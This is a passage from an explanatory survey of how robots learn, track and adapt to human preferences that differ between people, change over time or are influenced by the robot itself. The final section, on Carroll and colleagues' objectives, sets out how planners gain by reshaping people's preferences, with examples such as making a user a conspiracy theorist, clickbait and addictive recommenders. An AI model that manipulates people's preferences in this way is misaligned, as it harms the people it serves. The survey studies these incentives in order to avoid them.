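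The shared encoder and the leak both helped, but unevenly. On the two-legged Walker2d, the worst-off users scored 0.481 with the full method and 0.188 with neither component. On Hopper, adding the leak without the shared encoder lowered the average score from 0.680 to 0.643. On the four-legged Ant, the worst-off users averaged 0.165 even with the full method, far below the 0.5 at which they would have called a movement good.

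All of these users were simulated, and a weighted sum of three features described each user's preferences exactly. All of them had also supplied ratings for training, so the tests don't show how many ratings PREC would need from a new user to place them in the right group. Kim and colleagues plan to test the method with real people and physical robots.

### Partners who act on their preferences differently

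People with the same θ may still act differently, and a robot that models only one way of acting can misinterpret them. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) studies preferences about who does what. Someone unloading a dishwasher with a robot may want to handle the glasses themselves. The team's reward is the sum of a reward for the task, one for the robot's preferred actions and one for the person's. The robot starts with the first two and has to learn the third.

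After each human action, the robot updates its belief about the person's preferences, assuming the person expects it to make the best complementary move. A second version of the robot also gets a bonus for making the person's next choice informative. Suppose there are three bowls and one cup to load into a dishwasher. The team gets 10 points if the person handles the cup, 7 if the robot does, and 4 for each bowl, whoever handles it. If the robot takes the cup first, the person can only take bowls, so the robot learns nothing and the team ends up 3 points worse off than if the person had taken the cup. If the robot starts with a bowl, the person can still choose between the cup and a bowl.

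Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated tidying task with 100 random sets of preferences. Both versions did well with a partner who matched the robot's model, and also with one who averaged over everything the robot might do. Neither helped with a partner who chose actions to teach, and another robot that modeled its partner as a teacher did better than both. The information bonus reduced the reward in early rounds and didn't significantly improve performance overall. The bonus did help in a second task, where the partners had to divide two roles, but the robot that modeled its partner as a teacher again did best with the partner who taught.

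Learning was also easier here than it would be in a home, because the robot already knew the list of values that the person placed on actions and only had to work out which value went with which action.

Five people then tried the tidying task in a pilot study. In the last of three rounds, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the information-seeking robot, 72% with the version without the bonus, 62% with a robot that learned a single combined reward, and 48% with the one that expected teaching. Zhao and colleagues did no statistical tests because the sample was so small. With five people, one person scoring 50 points lower would reduce the average by ten points. All four robots learned from their partners, so the study can't show how much individual adaptation adds to a good pooled estimate.

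### Two people in the same room

A robot that serves one person at a time can avoid any loss in the passing-distance example by learning exactly what that person wants. But suppose a user who wants 1 metre and a user who wants 3 metres are sitting side by side. Even if the robot knows both preferences exactly, it has to pass them both at one distance d, and their total loss is

(d − 1)² + (d − 3)² = 2(d − 2)² + 2

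which is never less than 2. The robot again does best at 2 metres, where each person loses 1. This time the loss comes from a conflict between the two people, so a better estimate can't reduce it.

Designers also have to decide what makes a compromise fair. Suppose the person who wants 3 metres minds the same error nine times as much as the other. The robot minimises the total loss by passing at 2.8 metres, where the losses are 3.24 for the person who wants 1 metre and 0.36 for the other. It minimises the larger loss by passing at 2.5 metres, where each person loses 2.25. Designers can't choose between these rules just by knowing θ for both people. The factor of nine would also be hard to estimate, because recorded behaviour doesn't determine the scale of a person's reward.

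People may also have a reason to exaggerate. If the robot averages the distances two people ask for, the person who wants 1 metre can ask for 0. The robot then passes at 1.5 metres, which cuts that person's loss from 1 to 0.25 and raises the other's to 2.25. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling comparisons creates a similar incentive, because people can sometimes gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

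In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) note that most research on personal robots considers only one user's preferences. When caregivers are involved, designers typically build the caregivers' preferences in beforehand. Civit and colleagues propose a robot that weighs people's reasons while it works. In their case study, it mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a frailty assessment.

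Each argument has a base score τ between 0 and 1, and other arguments can support or attack it. If E is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, its final strength is

τ + (1 − τ) · E²/(1 + E²) when E is positive

τ − τ · E²/(1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose the caregiver wants the robot to stay within a metre of someone who might fall, but that person wants it 3 metres away. Both options start at 0.5. A recent stumble, with a strength of 0.8, supports staying close and attacks keeping away. The person's discomfort, with a strength of 0.6, supports keeping away and attacks staying close. E for staying close is 0.2, so that option rises to 0.52, the other falls to 0.48, and the robot stays close. If the person then walks steadily and the stumble's strength drops to 0.3, keeping away rises to 0.54, staying close falls to 0.46, and the robot keeps away.

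With this method, the caregiver and the care recipient can see which arguments decided the outcome, and the robot can change its decision without retraining. But the outcome depends on the base scores. If the person's discomfort had a base score of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the robot would have kept its distance even just after the stumble. Somebody has to decide how much discomfort should count against the risk of a fall, and the caregiver and the care recipient may disagree about that too.

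## When a person's goals change over time

A robot that has learned what one person wants may still be wrong about that person a month later. Suppose the home robot's owner has always carried mugs the long way round the laptop, and this week starts carrying them straight across. The owner may have stopped worrying about the laptop, which would be a change in θ. The mugs may be empty this week, so the same preference leads to a different route. The owner may have been trying out both routes and only now found the detour annoying. Or there may be a wet patch on the floor that the robot can't detect, in which case the new route isn't evidence of how the owner feels about the laptop.

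These explanations look alike in the first few observations, but they need different remedies.

| Explanation | What more observations would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The person has a new goal | Behaviour settles into a pattern that a different θ predicts well | Let θ change, and give old observations less weight |
| The preference depends on context | The old behaviour comes back whenever the old situation does | Add a feature that tells the situations apart |
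| The person is still learning what they like | Each choice depends on how earlier ones turned out | Model the learning, or let the person practise first |
| The model never fitted | No value of θ predicts the behaviour well | Act cautiously, then ask or add features |

The wrong remedy can do harm. If a robot treats a change caused by the wet patch as a new θ, it will keep carrying mugs over the laptop after the floor has dried. If it treats a change caused by empty mugs as a new θ, it has to relearn the owner's preference every time the mugs change from full to empty and back.

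### Twenty observations against two

Suppose θ has only two possible values, "careful" and "hurried", and each of the owner's actions points to the true value with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2. The robot starts at even odds and sees 20 actions in a row that point to "careful". If it assumes that θ never changes, it puts the odds of "careful" at 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Each action that points to "hurried" divides those odds by four, so the robot needs to see 20 of them to return to even odds.

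Real observations would be more mixed, since a fifth of them would point to the wrong value both before and after the change. But the robot would still take about as long to unlearn a preference as it took to learn it. After a thousand observations of a careful owner, it would need roughly another thousand once the owner became hurried.

The robot can instead use a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden quantity has some chance of switching value at every step. With a 5% chance of a switch, a robot with belief b in "careful" first adjusts it to

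b⁻ = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

and then updates b⁻ with the new observation in the usual way. After a run of observations that favour "careful", the belief levels off near 0.98, where each possible switch takes away as much certainty as each observation adds. One contrary observation lowers it to 0.78, and a second lowers it to 0.43.

Allowing for a switch makes the robot less certain and causes more false alarms. No matter how long the owner has been careful, the robot is only about 93% sure, just before the next observation, that the owner is still careful. A careful owner who never changes will also sometimes act out of character twice in a row, which is enough to push that belief below one half. The table shows how these effects vary with the assumed chance of a switch.

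| Assumed chance of a switch | Highest belief the robot can reach | Contrary observations in a row that push it below one half | Average wait for that many from an owner who hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 5 | 3,905 observations |
| 1% | 99.7% | 3 | 155 observations |
| 5% | 98.3% | 2 | 30 observations |

No single rate of change is right for everything a robot has to track. A pedestrian's destination can change within a minute, while the same person's feelings about spilled coffee may not change for years.

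An older method lets evidence fade without a model of switching. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, had in mind service robots whose users' preferences might change in the long run. Most IRL methods at the time collected all their observations before estimating anything, and Li and Burdick believed that theirs was the first to update the reward after each one. It stores only the current estimate and the latest observation, and takes one step in the direction that makes the observed action more likely:

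θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + α · (slope of log P(action | θ̂) at θ̂(t))

The step size α has much the same effect as the chance of a switch. For the owner who went round the laptop eight times in ten, θ̂ is 1.39. It takes about 21 short routes in a row to bring θ̂ down to zero if α is 0.1, but only about four if α is 0.5. At the larger step size, however, a single stray trip lowers θ̂ to 0.99. In one of their simulated tests, a robot watches cars to work out where the exit of a car park is. The exit stays in one corner, so the test measures how well the method learns a fixed reward, not how well it follows a changing one.

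### Preferences that depend on what just happened

A hidden Markov model with a fixed chance of switching treats changes as random, but some changes have an obvious trigger. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, give the example of a driver who becomes impatient behind a slow car and starts to value speed over a safe distance. They use the term "reward dynamics" for a person's different reward functions together with the rules for moving between them.

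In their model, a person is always in one of a few modes, such as cooperative or competitive, and each mode j has its own reward weights w_j. While in a mode, the person chooses between two clips of driving according to the noisily rational model with those weights. A second set of weights, v_j, determines which mode comes next. If every change of mode is equally likely beforehand, then

P(next mode is j | ξ) = exp(v_j·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(v_k·Φ(ξ))

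where ξ is the stretch of driving the person has just experienced, Φ(ξ) is its list of feature totals and the sum runs over all the modes k. Designers can also rule out some changes, for example a jump from a defensive mode to an aggressive one without a neutral mode in between.

Ordinary comparison questions would miss these changes in goals. Suppose a passenger wants the car to let others in 80% of the time when in a cooperative mode and 20% when in a competitive one. The passenger is in the competitive mode with probability 0.8 after another car cuts in and 0.2 after a polite merge. The passenger will then choose to let the next car in 32% of the time after being cut off and 68% after a polite merge. If the questions contain equal numbers of each situation, the answers will split 50–50 overall, and a model with one fixed reward will show no preference about letting others in.

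Basu and colleagues therefore ask questions in sequence. The person watches an opening clip, chooses between two continuations of it, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. The second answer can show how the earlier driving affected the person. In simulation, the method recovered the weights for both modes even when the simulated users answered noisily, but it learned the weights that govern mode changes more slowly.

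The study with real people was less conclusive. Ten people answered questions and then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they would like to ride in cars that followed different reward functions. They rated the two learned rewards significantly higher than altered or random versions. But the two rewards learned for each person were almost the same, with average rewards differing by only 6 to 12%, and people's ratings didn't depend significantly on their supposed mode. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different modes, and that a simulator may not make anyone angry. They also didn't compare the method with a single fixed reward fitted to the same people. The study therefore supports their method of learning weights, but gives no evidence that these people's preferences changed.

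If the robot can observe the trigger, it may not need modes. A feature for "another car has just cut in" would let one fixed θ produce both kinds of behaviour. Modes are more useful when the mood outlasts the event that caused it, or when designers can't list the possible triggers.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The noisily rational model assumes that people already know the value of each option. But someone who has just moved into a flat doesn't yet know where they like to keep their mug, and will put it in different places to find out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person.

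A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines. On each round, a player picks one of several options and receives a reward that is partly random. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which option to carry out, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees only what the person asks for, never the reward.

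If the person knows what they want and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can help simply by carrying out whichever option the person has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss then stays finite however long the game lasts. They also prove that the same robot can fail for ever with a person who is still learning what they want.

For example, suppose the owner knows that leaving the mug on the side table works well on half of all days. Leaving it on the desk would work well on 80% of days, but the owner hasn't tried that yet. On the first day the owner asks for the desk, and it works badly, which had a 20% chance of happening. On the second day the owner asks for the side table. The two options now have one request each, and the robot breaks the tie by following the more recent one. Because the owner's only experience of the desk is one bad day,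 the owner keeps asking for the side table. The side table then has more requests than the desk, and the robot takes each one as further evidence that the owner prefers it.

If the owner later asks for the desk again on a whim, the robot treats the request as a mistake and uses the side table. Without the robot, the owner would have had a second chance to find out that the desk is better. Instead, they lose an average of three good days in every ten, indefinitely. In the theory's terms, the owner and robot are an inconsistent pair, meaning that their average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero.

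A robot that models how a person learns what they prefer can give them experience of options they would otherwise abandon too soon. It tries every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise carries out the person's most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy converges on the best option as long as the person most often asks for the option that has worked best so far.

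They then trained a neural network to assist several kinds of simulated learner. Each game had four options and lasted 50 rounds, and each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help changed each learner's total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
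| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are promising or little tried, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot wrongly assumed that the person knew the best option, it was worse than no help for every type of learner except one. Poor inference is one cause of the harm. After watching five choices, the robot gave the true rewards a lower probability density than it had at the start for three of the five types of learner. Even with the correct model, the robot slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to their approximate training method.

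A person who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure learns poorly alone and keeps choosing bad options a fixed share of the time. But the robot can work out from each request whether the last result was good or bad, so in principle it can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards. In the experiment, this person and robot together lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2. Across all the strategies tested, pairs lost less when the person's choices gave more information about which option was best (r = −.82).

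A robot that models how a person learns can still assume the wrong kind of learning. The simulated learner that mostly picked the best option so far lost reward with every robot trained for a different type of learner. But robots trained for that learner helped all four imperfect learners. Because all the learners were computer programs, the results show that the assumption about learning matters, but not which assumption would suit real people.

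In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) extend the question to people who also don't know how their actions work. In one test, a simulated person learned to move around a five-by-five grid with rewards in two places. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. An observer who assumed the person had finished learning gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The inference was worst for the earliest demonstrations and improved as the person's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan point out that this supports the common experimental procedure of having people practise a task before researchers record them.

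Watching someone learn can also reveal preferences that skilled behaviour hides. For example, a machine might have two buttons, one meant to deliver an apple and the other a banana, but mix them up half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't tell from their choice which fruit they like. Someone new to the machine might press a button, get a banana, and press it again, which suggests that they like bananas. In the grid, a learner was more informative than a skilled demonstrator when both made many random choices, but less informative when both were reliable.

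People also learn what a robot can do as they work with it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) represents this learning as a reward function that changes over time. The robot chooses between showing the person one of its abilities and taking the best action given what the person already knows. In an experiment, human-robot teams did significantly better with this approach than with robots designed on the assumption that people would adapt to them completely. Robots with a fixed model of how people respond can influence them as intended over a handful of interactions, but fail once people get used to the robot's behaviour, according to *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025).

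Who leads can also change during a task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) describes a robot that carries an object with a person and tracks a changing measure of "stubbornness" to estimate when the person will take over. The measure is based on feedback from twenty people about when they would have taken the lead, but the human-robot team's performance was tested in simulation.

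### Noticing that the model has stopped fitting

The methods so far only work if the kind of change to expect is known in advance. A robot can also check how well its model predicts a person and become more careful when the predictions get worse. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with β, the noise setting in the noisily rational model, where a lower value means more random behaviour. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far the robot should trust its model. For example, if someone swerves around a coffee spill that the robot can't see, the robot's model will predict the swerve poorly, so a low β is appropriate even though the person is behaving sensibly.

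The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after each step the person takes. Between steps it moves the belief slightly towards uniform, for the same reason the earlier robot allowed a 5% chance of a switch. It then predicts where the person will go by averaging over the belief, and rejects any path on which the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment.

Suppose a person can step in four directions, one of which leads to their known goal. If the model is good, the person steps towards the goal 99.1% of the time and in each other direction 0.3% of the time. If the model is useless, each direction has a probability of 25%. The robot starts at even odds. After three steps towards the goal, it is 98% sure that the model is good, and puts the chance of a step to the left at 0.7%. That is under the threshold, so it may fly past on the left. If the person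 then takes one unexpected step to the right, confidence in the model drops to 43%, the chance of a step to the left rises to 14%, and the robot has to keep clear on both sides. (These figures leave out the small move towards uniform.)

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared the adaptive quadcopter with two others whose confidence in their model was fixed, one at a high level (β = 10) and one at a very low level (β = 0.05).

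- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three robots were about equally safe and fast.
- When people walked round a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to people and took longer.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

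The fixed settings were at opposite extremes, so these results don't show how much adapting improves on a sensible fixed value between them. The walkers also couldn't react to the robot, because they had walked before the simulation began. The safety check slightly underestimates risk, because it is based only on the riskiest moment of a path and not the total risk along it. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

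Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the method faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* by using a graphics processor to follow thousands of sampled futures at once. Their version can make about 125 predictions a second for one person. They tested it on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people, who walked between changing goals. With five people and 21 possible goals, it made 11 predictions a second, and the robot moved at an average of 0.7 metres a second.

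Caution became a problem when several people were present, because the places they might go covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that people standing still wouldn't suddenly move fast. They also reset the robot's belief to uniform whenever someone left a goal. A reset works well there because the robot can see when the old goal has stopped being relevant, whereas there is no equally visible sign when an owner stops caring about a laptop.

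The robot still had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between people and the model. They report no comparison with a robot that used a fixed β, so the tests show that the method can run in real time but not how much safer it makes a robot.

### How quickly a robot can notice

A monitor is only useful if it reacts before the robot does something dangerous. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates in advance the shortest and longest times the robot could take to reach a given estimate. It treats the robot's learning rule as a dynamical system whose state is the current estimate and whose input is the person's behaviour. The robot reaches the estimate fastest when that behaviour is as revealing as possible, and slowest when it is least revealing. In the example with two values of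 θ and a 5% chance of a switch, the belief needs at least two observations to fall from its peak to below one half.

Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, applies this to a robot that must detect when a person isn't walking to any goal in its model. In a simulated bookstore, the minimum time needed to detect this ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. At a normal walking speed of about 1.4 metres a second, the person covers between 1.3 and 3.8 metres in that time. These are best cases, so a robot that relies on detecting the problem needs at least that much room.

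The same calculation can be used to set how long a car should plan for more than one possibility. In one of the dissertation's examples, another driver might go straight or turn left. The car plans for both until a set time, then only for whichever seems true. When that time was too early, the car hadn't observed enough of the driver's behaviour and crashed. When it was set to the longest that learning the driver's intention could take, the car's plan was safe and still efficient.

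The dissertation also describes a monitor for cars that rely on other drivers to cooperate. A cautious car entering a roundabout can compute every situation from which another driver could force a collision, and stay out of all of them. This is safe but often prevents the car from merging. If the other driver seems to be making room, the monitor shrinks the set of situations the car has to avoid. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the car goes back to the full set. A simulated car without this check kept using the smaller set and collided. The cut-in car with a fixed θ̂ also lacked this check when it met a stubborn driver.

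### When no value of θ fits

A robot that serves someone needs more than a belief over θ. A belief shows which of the possible values is most likely, but its probabilities always add up to one, even if all the values are wrong. Suppose the robot considers two values of θ, and the owner does something that has a probability of 1% under the first and 0.1% under the second. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 91% sure of the first value, and after two more such actions it is 99.9% sure, even though that value gives each action a probability of only 1%.

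*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes this argument about robot arms that learn from demonstrations and pushes. It proposes that the arm estimate how well any of its possible objectives explains what the person did, and use that confidence to decide how much to learn from the person's action. One simple way to do this would be to multiply each update by the confidence. In the earlier example, a push away from the laptop raised θ̂ by 0.6. If the arm's features could hardly explain the push, and its confidence was therefore 0.1, the same push would raise θ̂ by only 0.06. If the robot has no feature for cats, this protects the estimate from a push meant to keep the mug away from a sleeping cat.

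*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) treats low confidence as a sign that the robot and the person care about different features. The dissertation covers detecting this both when people push a robot and when they steer one remotely with its assistance. In shared control, a robot that can't explain the user's commands can reduce its own share of control until it can. The dissertation also describes ways for people to teach the robot a missing feature directly. This is a more lasting remedy, because if an arm only ignores pushes it can't explain, its owner will have to push it again the next day.

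### What low confidence can't tell the robot

Low confidence shows that the robot's predictions are failing, but not why. When the owner carries a mug over the laptop for the first time, the robot's confidence falls in the same way whether the owner has a new goal, knows the mug is empty, is trying an experiment or is avoiding a puddle. A sensor fault would have the same effect, and a reaction to the robot itself might too. Lu and colleagues noticed that people often changed course because of where the researchers' robot was going.

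A robot can also be highly confident and wrong about where a person is going. If someone is walking to an unknown goal directly behind a known one, their movements will match the robot's predictions perfectly until they pass the known goal. Even accurate predictions don't show that a robot is serving someone well. The robot can correctly predict a new resident's request for the side table every day, although the desk would suit that person better.

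Caution also works better for some robots than for others. A quadcopter can give people more space when confidence in its predictions is low. A robot arm holding a full mug, or a car halfway through a merge, may have no action that is safe under every explanation of the person's behavior.

A robot that serves people can often find the cause most quickly by asking. With a question such as "Is it all right to go over the laptop now, or only when the mug is empty?", it can tell a new goal from a preference that depends on context in one exchange, while it might need many more trips to do so by watching. People can also announce changes without being asked. The robot mediator that Civit and colleagues designed lets the caregiver and the care recipient revise their arguments during the session. In one example, the robot first decides to repeat a set of frailty tests, but changes its decision after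 detecting a problem with the person's balance.

However, Andriella and colleagues warn that human feedback can be contradictory and may change over time, and that it isn't clear whether people stay willing to give it. A robot that stores an answer as a permanent fact is still treating preferences as fixed. It should give an answer less weight as it ages, just as it should with an observation.

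## When the robot changes what the person wants

Suppose the home robot carries coffee over its owner's laptop five times without a spill, and the owner stops minding and starts to enjoy getting coffee sooner. The robot's choice of route caused that change, and a planner that can predict such changes can also choose whether to cause them.

### Actions, evidence and preferences

Robots that influence people usually change what they do without changing what they want. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a car that estimates how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car slows down just as a wide gap comes up in the next lane, and the driver moves over. The driver still wants to travel at 25 metres a second, because the simulation assumes that people keep their driving style. The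 drivers who braked when Sadigh's car cut in front of them also still wanted what they had wanted before.

A robot can also distort the evidence about θ without changing θ. In the same simulation, a car that only watched the driver estimated after 50 seconds that the driver wanted to go 19.86 metres per second, about the speed of the car in front. A car that alternated between watching and probing estimated 23.56. Someone who saw only the first estimate might think that following the car in front had made the driver want to go more slowly.

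The owner with the laptop is a different case because θ itself changes. To show that θ changed, researchers would have to rule out both simpler explanations.

### A model in which θ can change

Carroll and colleagues represent this kind of change with the DR-MDP. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states s and actions a. It also has a set of possible reward parameters, each with its own reward function R_θ, and a transition function

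T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Here θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate these from preferences. A system influences θ if θ evolves differently from how it would have evolved had the system always done nothing.

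In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. A step without them turns him back. The table gives the score each version of Bob would assign to one step.

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob would originally want never to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but once he believed them he would want always to see them, even if he later stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

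The scores and transitions alone can't tell us whether the original Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same scores and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she has more energy, is glad of the nudge, and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the later Diana. A rule that uses only the scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong by those people's standards.

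### Keeping the reward learned at the start

Estimate-then-control amounts to a choice about whose judgement counts. On one reading that Carroll and colleagues give, learning a reward function first and then optimising it corresponds to what they call the initial-reward objective:

maximise E[Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)]

where θ₀ is the person's reward parameters when the engineers collected the data. The reading fits a robot whose engineers fit θ̂ to demonstrations before it starts work. It fits less well if people give feedback after an interaction, because the interaction may already have changed them.

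Under this objective, the planner scores everything with θ₀, so it gains nothing directly from changing θ. Carroll and colleagues show that the objective can still fail in three ways.

Treating preferences as fixed can lock in early ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his reward function, the best policy under that function is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest, the system would draw him back in, against his wishes at the time.

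They also describe a robot that does this in a kitchen from the video game *Overcooked*. A person and a robot make soup by putting three onions in a pot and then fetching a plate to serve it. Each soup earns 25 points, and the person also gets a small bonus of θ for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. In this model, people come to like whatever they do. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, with a bonus only for plates, and is about to pick up an onion because it's on the way. Delivering it would help the team's score but also raise θ to one half, and the person would then want to spend more time on onions. Judged by the original θ, that is a loss, so a robot that maximises the initial reward would block the person's way to the onions.

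The same objective can push someone away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man has a great ambition to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and hate it. The assistant encourages him anyway because it scores his life by his original ambition.

Another of their examples, a more contrived one, illustrates the mechanism with numbers. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, because he will then drink two. This outcome gets a perfect score of 0 by his original standards, but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still falls short of his target.

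The later person can also rate his new life arbitrarily low. Derek the poet scores each step of it at −10, and the objective would be the same if he scored each step at −1,000.

### Why refitting may not help

Engineers could collect new data every few months and refit θ̂. This works when something other than the system has changed the person's preferences, but if the system has caused or preserved a preference, the new data will tend to confirm it. Bob the conspiracy theorist will say that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the owner who has got used to the robot's route will say that the laptop doesn't matter.

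Refitting helps in some cases. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider a planner that replans at every step with the person's current θ, as if that θ were permanent. Many robots that update their estimates during a task work this way. This planner still encourages Derek to become a poet, but it stops once he hates it. It also leaves Bob alone if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one, as a planner with a fixed estimate would.

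### Scoring each moment by the current θ

A more capable planner would predict how θ will change and score each step by the θ the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

maximise E[Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)]

Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step gives the planner a reason to change those preferences. Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, because he still has his original preferences, and 100 at every later step. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30. The system will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans over three or more steps.

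A home robot could have the same incentive. Say the owner scores each trip by the wide route at 1 and each of the first five trips over the laptop at −2, but then gets used to them and scores each later one at 3. The total score for N trips is N by the wide route and 3N − 25 over the laptop, if N is at least 5. To maximize the total score, a robot that plans for 12 trips should take the wide route, while one that plans for 13 or more should keep going over the laptop until the owner stops objecting, and continue after that.

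Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions, where actions have predictable effects and the change can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than any they could reach without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. Any loss in score from influencing the person happens once, while the gain keeps accumulating.

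A planner with this objective may even do something that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but the planner chooses influence only because the influenced person scores both actions higher. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

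One possible defence of the real-time objective is that the system ought to change Bob if he really will be so much happier, but this assumes that scores from different versions of Bob are on the same scale and can be added together. Letting Bob raise his initial objection to match the length of the plan wouldn't help, because Bob the believer could raise his scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

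### Shorter horizons

Long horizons reward the robot for influencing the person, so designers might limit how far ahead it plans. Robots that use model predictive control already plan only a few seconds ahead, which is much too short to plan a change that takes five trips, but they can still cause one by accident. If θ̂ makes the laptop penalty too small, the robot will keep passing over the laptop and the owner may get used to it, even though the planner never counted that as a benefit.

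Some kinds of influence increase reward only over a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more immediate reward than an honest headline but leaves the user disillusioned. Suppose a user scores an ordinary article 2 and clickbait 3, but scores everything 0 after falling for clickbait. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead and replans after each article keeps choosing ordinary articles, because showing clickbait now would reduce the next article's score to 0. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender find ways to make its users addicted.

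There may be no simple threshold in horizon length either. In one constructed example, inaction earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that and eventually turning negative. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction is better for all others.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time, scoring each by how long the user is expected to keep watching that day. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly deploy this recommender and retrain its predictions on the results, it approaches the best long-horizon policy even though it only ever chooses the next video, provided the predictions are accurate enough. The same could happen to a home robot that plans a few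 seconds ahead, if engineers scored its movements by how satisfied its owners were at the end of the month.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
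| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everyone the person was before, so influence can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, influence away from the original preferences, and later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and still makes Derek a poet |
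| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how θ evolves | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers choose | Designers have to make the choice, and can still drive the person away from that version |
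| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

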